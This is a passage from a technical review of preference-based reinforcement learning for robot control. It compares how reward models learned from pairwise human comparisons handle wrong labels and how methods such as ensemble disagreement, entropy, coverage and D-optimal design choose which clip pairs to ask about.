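In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test, picking every query at random. On Walker, a single network did clearly worse than an ensemble. The answers came from 100 simulated annotators who made various errors, so the result may not hold for an error-free teacher, whose answers have less noise for averaging to remove.

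### Comparisons against numeric scores

Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against exact scores. A simulated teacher gave the true total reward of each segment, and the network learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains more information than a choice between two segments.

The team's explanation is that the rewards vary a lot in size. Squared error gives most weight to the largest totals, so a network can reduce it substantially while still ranking two mediocre clips in the wrong order. In the video games, clipping the rewards meant that the network effectively predicted only their sign, and neither approach was consistently better.

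The result concerns a teacher who scores clips perfectly, which people don't do. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

### Wrong answers

The assumption that 10 per cent of answers are random makes little difference when two totals are close, as in the example above, but it matters when a person's answer contradicts a confident prediction. Suppose the first clip's total is 8 points higher and the person picks the second clip, perhaps by pressing the wrong key. Under the plain formula, the loss is 8.0 and its slope with respect to the gap is almost 1, the maximum. With the 10 per cent assumption, the loss is 3.0 and the slope is 0.006, so the answer has almost no effect on the network. The drawback is that a correct answer also has almost no effect when the network's prediction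 is confident but wrong.

Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, which replaces the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05) and which they present as following the 2017 method. On Walker, with 500 queries and a teacher who was wrong one time in ten, the gains over five runs were marginal. But the 2017 method changed the prediction rather than the label, so it treats an obvious error very differently. In the example with the 8-point lead, smoothing leaves a loss of 7.6 and a slope of 0.95. It keeps the network from becoming too confident, because the loss is lowest at a lead of 2.9 points, but it doesn't discount answers that look wrong. The B-Pref result is therefore weak evidence against the 2017 assumption.

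Later methods try to identify the wrong answers. RIME, published by Cheng and colleagues in 2024, keeps an answer if it is close to what the reward model predicts and flips its label if it is far off. Li and colleagues found that RIME's performance still fell steeply as the share of wrong labels rose. On Walker, where a perfect score is about 1,000, it scored 848 with 10 per cent of labels flipped at random, 633 with 20 per cent, 363 with 30 per cent and 120 with 40 per cent.

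RIME checks the answers using a model trained on those same answers, so it handles errors worst on pairs where the model's predictions are uncertain. On HalfCheetah, with 30 per cent of labels wrong, RIME scored 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs of clips with the closest predicted total rewards.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter errors. RIME came first in 6 per cent of the HalfCheetah settings, 37 per cent of the Walker settings and 44 per cent of the Quadruped settings. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first about 25 per cent of the time, so RIME did badly on HalfCheetah and fairly well on the other two. Li and colleagues nevertheless take the results as a sign that filtering often doesn't help.

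The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Li and colleagues also had Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that processes images and text, answer queries about balancing a pole on a cart. The smallest version got 46 per cent of its answers wrong, which is close to guessing, but its errors were mostly on pairs that looked alike. The resulting policy scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. On a harder task with a robot arm and a football, the same model's answers were about as unreliable, and the policy failed.

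Xue and colleagues restrict what the reward model can express when the answers come from many people. Their network compresses each state and action into a short random code, and a penalty keeps the codes close to a fixed bell-shaped distribution. This narrows the range of predicted rewards and keeps them steadier as new answers arrive. With 100 simulated annotators, PEBBLE's score on Walker fell by about half, and adding the penalty restored nearly all of the loss. These annotators all answered from the same true reward and differed only in their errors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people want different things.

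### Hypothesis-space batch cutting

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a process of elimination. It starts from the set of all reward functions that the network could represent, and each answer rules out the functions that would have given the rejected clip the higher total reward.

In this simple form the method is fragile. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, later answers can outweigh a wrong one, but here a single wrong answer permanently rules out the teacher's real reward function. Xie and colleagues therefore process the answers in batches of $N$ and let every candidate disagree with a few. A candidate $\theta$ gets one vote for each answer it agrees with, and it survives batch $i$ if its number of votes $V_i(\theta)$ satisfies

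$$V_i(\theta) \ge \lfloor (1-c)N \rfloor$$

The constant $c$, called the conservativeness level, is the largest share of wrong answers expected in any batch. With ten answers per batch and $c = 0.2$, a candidate reward function needs at least eight votes to stay in. If no batch contains more than two wrong answers, the teacher's real reward function always gets at least eight votes and never drops out.

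Nobody can list all the weights a neural network might have, so the program keeps a sample of 16 networks:

1. It replaces the yes-or-no votes with smooth approximations and adjusts each network's weights to satisfy all the batches so far.
2. It checks the networks against the exact rule and discards any that fail.
3. It fills the gaps with slightly altered copies of the survivors.
4. It uses the average of the 16 as the reward and asks about new pairs on which they disagree.

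Xie and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of queries needed when the answers contain no errors. This limit grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of comparisons the learned reward may still get wrong. The standard limit for randomly chosen pairs grows faster, roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Their limit also depends on two measures of how complicated the reward model and the task are. These are hard to calculate for a neural network, so the limit doesn't give experimenters a number of answers to collect.

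The experiments compared batch cutting with three networks trained on the Bradley-Terry loss, over five runs. The table shows the average true return for different shares of wrong answers. With the true reward, the same controller scored 149 on Cartpole, 473 on Walker and 210 on Humanoid.

| Task | Method | 0% wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Bradley-Terry | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
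| | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Walker-walk | Bradley-Terry | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Humanoid stand-up | Bradley-Terry | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

Batch cutting's score falls much less than the Bradley-Terry baseline's as the number of wrong answers increases. The advantage was smaller when a four-legged robot had to stand up on its hind legs, where wrong answers lowered the baseline's score from −62 to −101 and batch cutting's from −44 to −76.

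The comparison favours batch cutting in several ways. Xie and colleagues set $c$ to the actual share of wrong answers, which is unknown when real people give the answers. That may not matter much, because on Walker with 20 per cent wrong answers, setting $c$ to 0.3 made little difference, although setting it to zero made the results much worse. The baseline used three networks while batch cutting used 16, and the baseline had neither the 10 per cent assumption nor a filter such as RIME. Xie and colleagues also flipped labels at random, which leaves out the errors on similar-looking clips that Li and colleagues describe.

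The guarantee's conditions are also harder to meet with human answers than they look. If each answer independently has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, about a third of all batches of ten will contain more than two errors, and one such batch is enough to rule out the real reward function. Slightly different functions may remain and work just as well, but the proof no longer covers them. The experiments also did not train a policy. The robot planned its movements by simulating hundreds of possible action sequences, so it is unclear how well the learned rewards would work with PPO or SAC.

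### Checking the reward model

The simplest check is accuracy on held-out answers, which is how often the model gives the higher total reward to the clip the person preferred. Guessing scores 50 per cent. If the person gets one answer in ten wrong, even a perfect model scores about 90 per cent. A model that gives every clip a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so a held-out loss above that is worse than having no model. With 700 answers and $1/e$ of them held out, an accuracy of 80 per cent is uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

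If the held-out answers are chosen at random, most will be about clips from earlier policies, and the model may predict those well while failing on what the robot does now. A stricter test is to predict each new batch of answers before training on it. Even then, accuracy on clips of equal length can't show whether the predicted rewards are all off by the same constant.

On a benchmark, the experimenter can also compare the answers with the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) does this for two sets of human answers about a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and finds that 60 per cent of the answers in one set and 55 per cent in the other contradict the true reward. The paper treats these answers as noise, but random mistakes alone would produce a rate of at most about 50 per cent. The 60 per cent rate therefore suggests that people were judging something other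 than what the benchmark rewards. If so, a reward model could predict held-out answers well and still produce a policy that scores poorly on the benchmark.

The last check is to plot the learned reward and the true reward over an episode. Lee and colleagues did this for policies trained with PEBBLE and an error-free teacher, and found the two curves reasonably well aligned on all four B-Pref tasks, apart from the difference in scale that the tanh function causes. They judged this by eye and only on behaviour that the trained policy produced, so the plots don't show how the model scores movements that the policy has stopped making or has never tried.

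## Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement

A robot's trajectories contain far more pairs of segments than a person could compare. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 951 50-step segments, so two episodes offer about 900,000 pairs with one segment from each. A budget of 700 queries covers almost none of them, and many would be wasted on pairs whose answer the reward model already predicts correctly. Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid such pairs by asking about those on which their three reward models disagreed most. PrefPPO uses the same rule, although the evidence that it beats picking pairs at random is thin and comes mostly from one task.

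### The algorithm

The program chooses each batch of queries in four steps:

1. It draws candidate pairs at random from the robot's trajectories. In the 2017 version it draws ten times as many as it will ask about, so a batch of 50 queries starts from 500 candidates.
2. Each reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict how likely the teacher is to prefer the first segment of each pair.
3. The program computes the variance of these probabilities. With three models predicting $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and a mean of $\bar p$, the variance is

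$$\text{Var} = \frac{(p_1-\bar p)^2 + (p_2-\bar p)^2 + (p_3-\bar p)^2}{3}$$

4. It sorts the candidates by variance and sends the top tenth to the teacher.

The program computes the variance over predicted preferences because reward models can give very different rewards and still predict the same answer. Suppose three models put the first segment ahead by 4, 6 and 9 points. Their predicted probabilities are 0.98, 0.998 and 0.9999, and the variance is below 0.0001. Despite the different leads, all three models predict that the teacher will choose the first segment, so there is little reason to ask. Leads of 2.2, 0 and −2.2 points are closer together, but they give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a variance over a thousand times as large.

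Christiano and colleagues wrote only that each model predicts which segment the teacher will prefer. Lee and colleagues, in their benchmark B-Pref, specify that the predictions are probabilities. If each model voted for a segment instead, then with only three models the variance would be either 0 for a unanimous vote or 0.22 for a split, and the program could not rank the split pairs against each other.

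### Ignorance and near-ties

The table shows the predictions of three reward models for four candidate pairs.

| Predictions | Mean | Variance | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.019 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

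Disagreement sampling would choose the pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 first. One model predicts a 90% chance that the teacher will prefer the first segment and another predicts a 10% chance, so either answer will be evidence against one of them. If all three models correctly predict 0.5, the two segments are about equally good, and a person's answer will be close to a coin toss however many times they compare the pair.

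Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. It is highest, at one bit, when the two answers are equally likely, and zero when one of them is certain. Three of the pairs in the table have a mean prediction of 0.5, so the entropy of the mean is one bit for all three. It therefore can't distinguish a near-tie from disagreement between the models, but the variance can. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answer itself. Entropy mixes the two, whereas variance across an ensemble is meant to isolate the epistemic part.

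The last column of the table measures that part directly. If each of the three models is equally likely to be the right one, the expected information gain is the amount by which one answer should reduce the uncertainty about which it is:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{H(p_1)+H(p_2)+H(p_3)}{3}$$

where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(\bar p)$ measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the subtracted average measures how unpredictable it would remain if we knew which model was right. For predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the three entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits. Subtracting their average, 0.65, from $H(\bar p) = 1$ leaves a gain of 0.35 bits.

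When the predictions don't differ too much, the gain in bits is roughly

$$I \approx \frac{\text{Var}}{2\ln 2 \;\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

Variance therefore ranks pairs much as information gain does when the pairs have similar mean predictions. It undervalues disagreement when the mean prediction $\bar p$ is close to 0 or 1, where $\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$ is small. For example, predictions of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.7 from three models have less than half the variance of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, but the expected information gain is about the same.

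The ideal query is the one whose answer would most improve the policy. Economists call this improvement the expected value of information. Lee and colleagues explain in the PEBBLE paper that no program can compute it, because doing so requires averaging over every trajectory that the updated policy might produce. Christiano and colleagues would also have preferred to choose queries this way, and they describe their own rule as crude. A query can reveal a lot about the reward without improving the policy. For example, three reward models may disagree sharply about whether crawling backwards is worse than lying still. An answer would settle the matter, but a robot that has already learned to walk will do neither.

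### Uniform, entropy, coverage and hybrid sampling

B-Pref compares disagreement sampling with five other schemes. Uniform sampling, the baseline for the other schemes, chooses the pairs to ask about at random, so it needs no ensemble or extra predictions.

Entropy sampling also starts from a large random batch, but it ranks the pairs by how close a single model's prediction is to 0.5. Lee and colleagues introduced it to this line of work with PEBBLE, where it is the default. With human teachers, its weakness is that it selects pairs of nearly equal clips as well as pairs the model doesn't understand. The ranking also depends on which model the program uses. If three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the same pair, the second gives it the highest possible score and the other two give it less than half of that.

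Tests with an error-free simulated teacher partly hide this weakness. The teacher correctly picks the segment with more true reward even when the difference is a hundredth of a point, whereas a person comparing the same two clips would be guessing. Entropy sampling therefore probably looks better in these tests than it would with people.

Coverage sampling ignores the models' predictions and tries to spread the queries over everything the robot has done. The program joins the states of both segments in a pair into one list of numbers, treats the list as a point, and measures the straight-line distance between points. It then picks pairs one at a time so that no candidate is far from its nearest chosen pair. Lee and colleagues note that swapping the two segments of a pair moves the point, although the question is the same. Timing causes a similar problem, because two clips of the same walk,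 half a stride apart, have different joint angles at every time step. Their points may be far from each other, so the program could treat them as different behaviour.

In the two hybrids, the program first uses disagreement or entropy to cut the candidates down to an intermediate batch, then uses coverage to choose a varied set from that batch. This is meant to avoid asking several versions of the same uncertain question.

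### Tests against random pairs

Christiano and colleagues (2017) tested disagreement sampling by choosing pairs at random instead and keeping everything else the same. The robot tasks used 700 simulated answers and five runs per variant, and the video games used 5,500 answers and three runs. The team concluded that disagreement sampling "in some tasks actually impairs performance", but kept it in the algorithm. Some of the differences, in either direction, may be luck, because five runs are few for a training process that the team found less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning. Still, the test gives no general reason to prefer disagreement sampling to random pairs.

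Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), several of whom had worked on the 2017 method, dropped the disagreement rule in a follow-up on video games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents to play nine games with up to 6,800 answers about clips of roughly 1.7 seconds. They write that they would ideally have chosen clips by the reward model's uncertainty, but the ensemble's estimates did not improve on uniform sampling and made the reward model slower to update. They don't report a separate experiment on this, so the size of any difference is unknown. The slowdown matters more in video games, where the reward model processes images, than in robot tasks with small networks.

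The first clear gain came with PEBBLE. Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling over ten runs each, using an error-free teacher. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, but neither improved on it on Walker and Cheetah, which they consider relatively simple.

One possible explanation is that random pairs already teach the reward model enough on an easy task, so choosing pairs better can't improve the result. PEBBLE's final scores with 1,400 answers matched those of ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. Lee and colleagues compare their results on the easy tasks to those of Ibarz and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't fit well because the nine video games in the latter study weren't all easy. They included Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which Ibarz and colleagues chose because they are hard to explore, and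 on which preferences alone produced no progress. Evidently, difficulty alone doesn't make disagreement useful.

B-Pref returned to Quadruped to test all six schemes, with ten runs each and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Lee and colleagues again trained the robot with PEBBLE. Disagreement and entropy did better than the other schemes. Coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

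Lee and colleagues also counted ties, using the Equal teacher, which declares a tie when two segments earn nearly the same reward. With 2,000 queries, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other schemes and still led to better policies. They take this to mean that uncertain pairs are informative even when the answer is a tie. That is plausible, since a tie corrects a model that predicted a clear winner. But the better policies could also have caused some of the extra ties, because the Equal teacher's threshold rises with the robot's average return, so it declares more ties when the robot learns faster.

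The two positive results come from overlapping teams and use the same learning method on the same task, so they are not fully independent. B-Pref covers four tasks, but its sampling comparison covers only Quadruped, where the PEBBLE paper had already found a gain. B-Pref's result makes it more likely that the gain on Quadruped is real, but doesn't show that it extends to other robots.

Later researchers have read this evidence in opposite ways. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement throughout, saying that it reliably gave better policies than the other schemes in B-Pref. They present no scores for those schemes, so the paper doesn't show how large the advantage was or on which tasks it appeared. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement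 Learning*, cite the PEBBLE paper and Ibarz and colleagues as evidence that elaborate schemes often beat random pairs only marginally. The PEBBLE and B-Pref tests support a gain on one hard task, but they aren't enough to conclude whether disagreement sampling helps in general.

The most recent controlled test supports the sceptics' view, though it tested entropy rather than ensemble disagreement. *LEMUR* (2026) presents a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting preferences, which picks pairs at random by default. In one experiment, the program instead drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and asked about the most uncertain ones, with the number of queries and the clip length held constant. The gain was modest, and random pairs recovered most of the achievable return. In a related experiment that varied clip length, the length mattered significantly more than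 the choice of pairs.

The comparison with clip length is less useful for deciding how to spend a person's time. A simulated teacher judges long and short clips equally quickly, but a person's time per answer grows roughly in proportion to clip length. Doubling the length may therefore help as much as *LEMUR* suggests but take the person nearly twice as long. Choosing better pairs requires only more computing, provided people find them no harder to judge.

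Newer methods often have their own selection rule but don't settle the question. *SENIOR* (2025), for example, has a simulated teacher answer queries on six Meta-world arm tasks and compares the method with five existing ones, including PEBBLE. *SENIOR* changes both how the robot explores and how pairs are chosen, so a higher score than PEBBLE's can't be attributed to the choice of pairs alone. To isolate the effect of the sampling rule, an experimenter has to keep the learner, the exploration and the budget fixed and change only how pairs are chosen, as the PEBBLE and B-Pref tests did.

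### The missing test with PrefPPO

None of these experiments compares disagreement sampling with random sampling in PrefPPO. The B-Pref comparison used PEBBLE, and every PrefPPO score in that benchmark comes from disagreement sampling. The PEBBLE paper also used disagreement sampling for its version of PrefPPO, as did Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald in 2022. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) kept an ensemble of three and described it as key to choosing queries.

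The closest substitute is the 2017 test on robots, because it used an on-policy algorithm similar to PPO. Its mixed result may be a better guide to PrefPPO than PEBBLE's gain on Quadruped. Disagreement sampling may affect the two learners differently because PEBBLE keeps its old experience and, in the standard version, may show the teacher a clip from much earlier in training. PrefPPO discards its experience after each round, so its candidates should come from the robot's recent behaviour. These candidates are less varied and include fewer unusual pairs to select. Disagreement sampling could therefore help less, because it can't return to earlier behaviour that the reward model never learned to judge, or do less harm, because it can't waste queries on behaviour the robot has given up.

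Without a test of disagreement against uniform sampling in PrefPPO, published comparisons with PEBBLE are harder to interpret. When both methods use disagreement, as in B-Pref, the scores don't show how PrefPPO would perform with the rule that suits it best. If disagreement helps PEBBLE on Quadruped but does nothing for PrefPPO, part of the gap between them on that task comes from the choice of queries. The original PEBBLE experiments used different rules for the two methods, with entropy sampling for PEBBLE. Repeating B-Pref's PrefPPO runs with uniform sampling would show whether disagreement helps PrefPPO, and would be easy because the B-Pref code already includes the method.

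### Near-duplicates in a batch

Disagreement sampling scores each pair separately, but the program sends pairs to the teacher in batches. In B-Pref's Quadruped runs with 2,000 queries, PEBBLE sent 200 pairs at a time and updated the reward model only after receiving all 200 answers. A walking robot repeats nearly the same movement with every stride, so many of the 2,000 or so candidate pairs for such a batch may involve essentially the same comparison.

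Suppose the reward models disagree about whether dragging a hind leg is worse than hopping, and 30 of the 200 highest-scoring pairs show a drag next to a hop. The first few answers would resolve this disagreement, but the other two dozen or so pairs are already in the batch, so the teacher will still be asked about them. Random sampling would have included such pairs only as often as they occur. If two pairs are exact duplicates and the teacher makes no errors, the second answer adds nothing because it is certain to match the first.

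Smaller batches reduce the waste because the program can recalculate the variance after each one. But the reward model then needs retraining more often, and the teacher has to be available more often. The 2017 method collected answers while training continued, so it was less prone to this waste than methods that stop training to collect a large batch.

The hybrids in B-Pref are meant to remove duplicates, yet they did not beat plain disagreement or entropy on Quadruped. Duplicates may do little harm there, or distances between lists of states may be a poor way to detect them. The results fit either explanation.

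### Three similar networks

An ensemble of three gives a very rough estimate of variance. If the predictions of many possible networks followed a bell curve, a variance estimated from three of them would typically be off by about 100 per cent of the true value. With 16 networks, which Xie and colleagues used for batch cutting, the typical error would be about 37 per cent. Picking the top tenth of candidates makes the problem worse because it favours pairs on which the three networks happen to disagree more than a larger ensemble would, so some of the selected pairs are not unusually uncertain.

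Agreement can also be misleading. The three networks have the same structure and learn from the same pool of answers, so they may all make the same mistake. If all three predict 0.95 for the segment in a pair that the teacher would reject, the variance is zero, and disagreement sampling won't select that pair while they agree. Random sampling would eventually select such a pair. Training each network on a resampled set of answers, as the 2017 method did, makes shared mistakes less likely but can't rule them out, because resampling doesn't add new answers from the teacher.

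Networks can also agree because none of them has learned anything about the movements shown. A network that gives unfamiliar movements rewards close to zero predicts about 0.5 when both segments are unfamiliar. Three such networks give the same predictions as they would for a true near-tie, so the program can't distinguish the two cases. A heavy penalty on large weights makes this more likely because it pushes the networks towards small outputs wherever the human answers don't require larger ones. Before the first answers arrive, any disagreement reflects only the networks' random starting weights, so the first batch might as well be chosen at random.

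### Odd clips

Reward models trained on a few hundred answers tend to disagree most about behaviour unlike anything in the clips those answers compared. Once a robot has begun to walk, they may disagree most about an old clip of it lying on its back and kicking. The teacher's answer would make the reward model more accurate about kicking, which the policy no longer does.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simple navigation task. A point in a ten-by-ten square moves up to one unit in each direction per step and has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. They trained the policy with PEBBLE and plotted the segments each sampling scheme chose against the places the current policy visited. Both disagreement and uniform sampling typically chose segments outside those places. Asking about recently collected segments instead made learning significantly faster and required only a small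 change to the code.

This helps to explain how choosing pairs by disagreement can improve the reward model overall and still do little for the policy. But uniform sampling had the same problem, because it also drew from the whole store of old experience. The experiment is therefore evidence against asking about old clips under either rule, and weaker evidence about whether disagreement is a better way to choose among recent ones. Old clips also can't fully explain the weak results, because in 2017 the candidates came from trajectories that the policy was producing as it trained, and disagreement still hurt on some tasks.

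Some queries about odd clips can still be useful. The policy is trained to maximize the reward model's output, so if the model mistakenly gives a high reward to an untried movement, the robot may soon start doing it. A query about that movement could correct the mistake in advance. But variance alone doesn't distinguish a movement the robot is about to adopt from one it has abandoned. *UBP2* (2026) similarly criticizes uniform, disagreement, entropy and coverage sampling for largely ignoring how much reward a segment is likely to earn and for considering only a small random batch of candidates. Its rule also takes the predicted preference into account and ranks pairs across all the stored experience.

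### Pairs that people cannot judge

A pair that is highly informative in theory may be impossible for a person to judge. The reward models take exact joint angles and speeds as input, so they may disagree about two clips that look the same on video, or about two kinds of fall, neither of which the rater can call better. In the first case the rater will guess or declare a tie, and in the second they may well answer "can't tell". If a selection rule raised the share of unusable answers from 6 per cent, the rate in the drone study, to 30 per cent, 700 queries would yield 490 labels instead of 658.

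Wrong answers could harm learning more than missing ones. Similar-looking clips are one case where Li and colleagues expect people to make mistakes. If the reward models also have trouble telling those clips apart, selecting uncertain pairs will produce an unusually large share of wrong labels. Random sampling would include more pairs with obvious answers, which are less informative but which people label correctly.

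An error-free simulated teacher doesn't have this problem, because it can compare any two totals. The PEBBLE test that found a gain on Quadruped used such a teacher. B-Pref's count of ties comes closer to real conditions, since it shows that disagreement sampling can still help when many segments are too similar to rank. But the Equal teacher recognises every near-tie and reports it as a tie, which the reward model then learns from, whereas a person who can't see the difference may pick a side at random.

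*DAPPER* (2025) builds this limit into the simulated teacher. The teacher records which of two trajectories comes closer to the desired behaviour, and labels the pair as distinguishable only if a measure of the difference between them exceeds a threshold. The experiments count how many queries each method needs at several levels of this threshold. This makes the comparison of selection rules more realistic, because questions that nobody could answer count against a method. A further test with real people would need to record the time per answer and the number of unusable labels as well as the final policy's score, since disagreement sampling could need fewer queries but take more of people's time.

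## Other ways to choose what to ask

A pair of clips can be a poor question even when an ensemble of reward models disagrees about which clip is better. The rater's answer may reveal little about the rest of the reward, the robot may no longer behave as it does in the clips, or the rater may see no difference between them. If a single policy produced all the candidate clips, there may be no good pair among them. Researchers have proposed a fix for each of these problems and have tested many of the fixes by modifying PEBBLE.

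### The value of an answer

Before neural reward models, robot researchers often wrote the reward as a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the edge of the road. Each possible set of weights is a point in space, and an error-free answer rules out every point on one side of a plane. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used this to choose questions, a method called volume removal. Their program looks for a pair to compare where even the less informative of the two possible answers rules out as much of the space as possible. If every answer halves the remaining space, ten answers leave about a thousandth of the original.

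When people make errors, the program can't delete a candidate reward function outright, so it reduces the candidate's probability instead. A candidate that gave the first clip a probability $p$ of winning loses a share $1-p$ of its weight if the person picks that clip, and a share $p$ otherwise. Averaged over all candidates, the smaller of the two possible losses is

$$\min(\bar p,\; 1-\bar p)$$

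This is largest when the mean prediction $\bar p$ is 0.5, whatever the individual predictions are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every candidate predicts 0.5 for two identical clips, so the pair gets the highest possible score. All candidates then lose half their weight, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

Biyik and colleagues pointed out this flaw in *Asking Easy Questions* and replaced volume removal with expected information gain, the measure defined in the previous section. A question about two identical clips has no expected gain. The measure also favours questions that a person can answer with confidence. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. If they give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 that the person prefers the first clip, the answer is worth 0.71 bits, because the person should find the choice easy whichever function is right. If the probabilities are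 0.6 and 0.4, the answer is worth only 0.03 bits. In their simulations and user study, this rule produced easier questions and faster learning. The program can also stop asking when the best remaining question isn't worth the effort of answering.

Switching from disagreement to information gain probably changes little for a neural reward model, because the two measures rank pairs of clips similarly unless the mean prediction is near 0 or 1. Also, the "easy" questions are identified only from the reward models' predictions, and two clips with very different predicted rewards may still look the same on video.

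Neither measure estimates how much the answer would improve the policy. To calculate this exactly for 500 candidate pairs, a program would have to refit the reward model and train a policy for each of the two possible answers to each pair. Choosing one query would therefore require 1,000 refits and 1,000 trained policies, or a billion simulation steps at a million steps per policy. The program would then have to score the policies without knowing the true reward.

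*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) discusses a narrower goal, which is to find the policy whose behaviour would be most informative to compare with a reference policy. Even this is NP-hard in general. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and action. The bonus for information is instead a convex function of those frequencies, which can have many separate peaks, and the search has to find the highest one. The paper cites earlier work that found the problem intractable even in small environments whose rules are fully known.

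### Designing a whole batch

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid that search by generating varied behaviour at random and then choosing carefully what to ask about. Their reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. For each pair of trajectories, the program subtracts one discounted feature total from the other to get a vector $x$, and it records what past questions have covered in a matrix $V$. It repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of $V$, a rule that statisticians call greedy D-optimal design. Since

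$$\det(V + xx^\top) = \det(V)\,(1 + x^\top V^{-1}x)$$

the best pair is the one with the largest $x^\top V^{-1}x$.

This helps avoid the near-duplicates that can fill a batch under disagreement sampling. Suppose the two features are speed and posture, and $V$ starts as the identity matrix. Thirty pairs differ by 2 in speed only, and one pair differs by 1 in posture only. Each speed pair scores 4 and the posture pair scores 1, so the program picks a speed pair first. The scores of the other 29 speed pairs then fall to 0.8, so the program picks the posture pair next. It can make both choices before anyone has answered because the scores depend only on the features of the clips.

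The full procedure has four steps:

1. The program draws a random set of reward weights, close to its current estimate where past answers pin the weights down and more varied where they don't. It trains a policy on them.
2. It runs this policy and a reference policy and stores the resulting pairs without asking about them.
3. Once the determinant has grown by a set factor, it selects questions greedily. It stops when they would be as informative, by this measure, as asking about every stored pair once.
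4. It sends the selected questions to the teacher together and refits the reward weights.

The greedy choice achieves at least $1-1/e$, or 63 per cent, of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$, so a person can answer many questions in one sitting. The team also proves a limit on regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best one during training. Ignoring logarithmic terms, and with high probability, it is at most proportional to

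$$\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T}$$

The average shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The constant $\kappa$ reflects how little an answer reveals when one trajectory is far better than the other. It is at least 4, and it reaches about 3,000 if one trajectory can score 8 points higher than the other.

In the worst case, any method with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs a number of questions proportional to $T$, so these guarantees don't ensure fewer questions. A separate guarantee covers the quality of the final policy, but only for a simpler version of the method that explores without trying to perform well and asks a question in every round. Both results assume that the features are known and that the learner reliably finds a nearly optimal policy, which PPO doesn't guarantee. For a neural network with thousands of weights in place of a few features, the $d^3$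 term would make the limit too large to be useful.

The experiment used Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, with synthetic answers and ten runs per method. All versions performed nearly as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The version with the design step performed best and asked significantly fewer questions than the same method without it. This comparison is unusually relevant to PrefPPO because both versions used PPO and differed only in the design step. But Cartpole is among the easiest control tasks, and the team didn't compare the design step with ensemble disagreement.

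### Clips the policy would still produce

A reward model can be accurate on nearly everything in the store and still be useless to the current policy. Suppose the store holds 90 trajectories of a robot crawling and ten of it walking. The reward model ranks any two crawls correctly and ranks every walk above every crawl, but its ranking of two walks is no better than chance. If we draw both clips at random, only 1 per cent of pairs show two walks, so the model's accuracy is 99.5 per cent. But the robot already walks, and improving its walk requires a reward model that can tell which of two walks is better. Only one random question in a hundred would compare two walks and so help train the model to do this.

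Hu and colleagues call this problem query-policy misalignment. They support their diagnosis with a bound on the error in the learner's estimates of future reward:

$$\text{average error} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ is the error the learner adds when it estimates future totals of the learned reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first term is $100\,\epsilon$. Errors on behaviour the robot has abandoned don't appear in the bound. But the bound only covers how accurately the learner evaluates its current policy. To improve, the robot has to try actions it rarely takes, and a small $\epsilon$ doesn't guarantee that the reward model is accurate for those actions.

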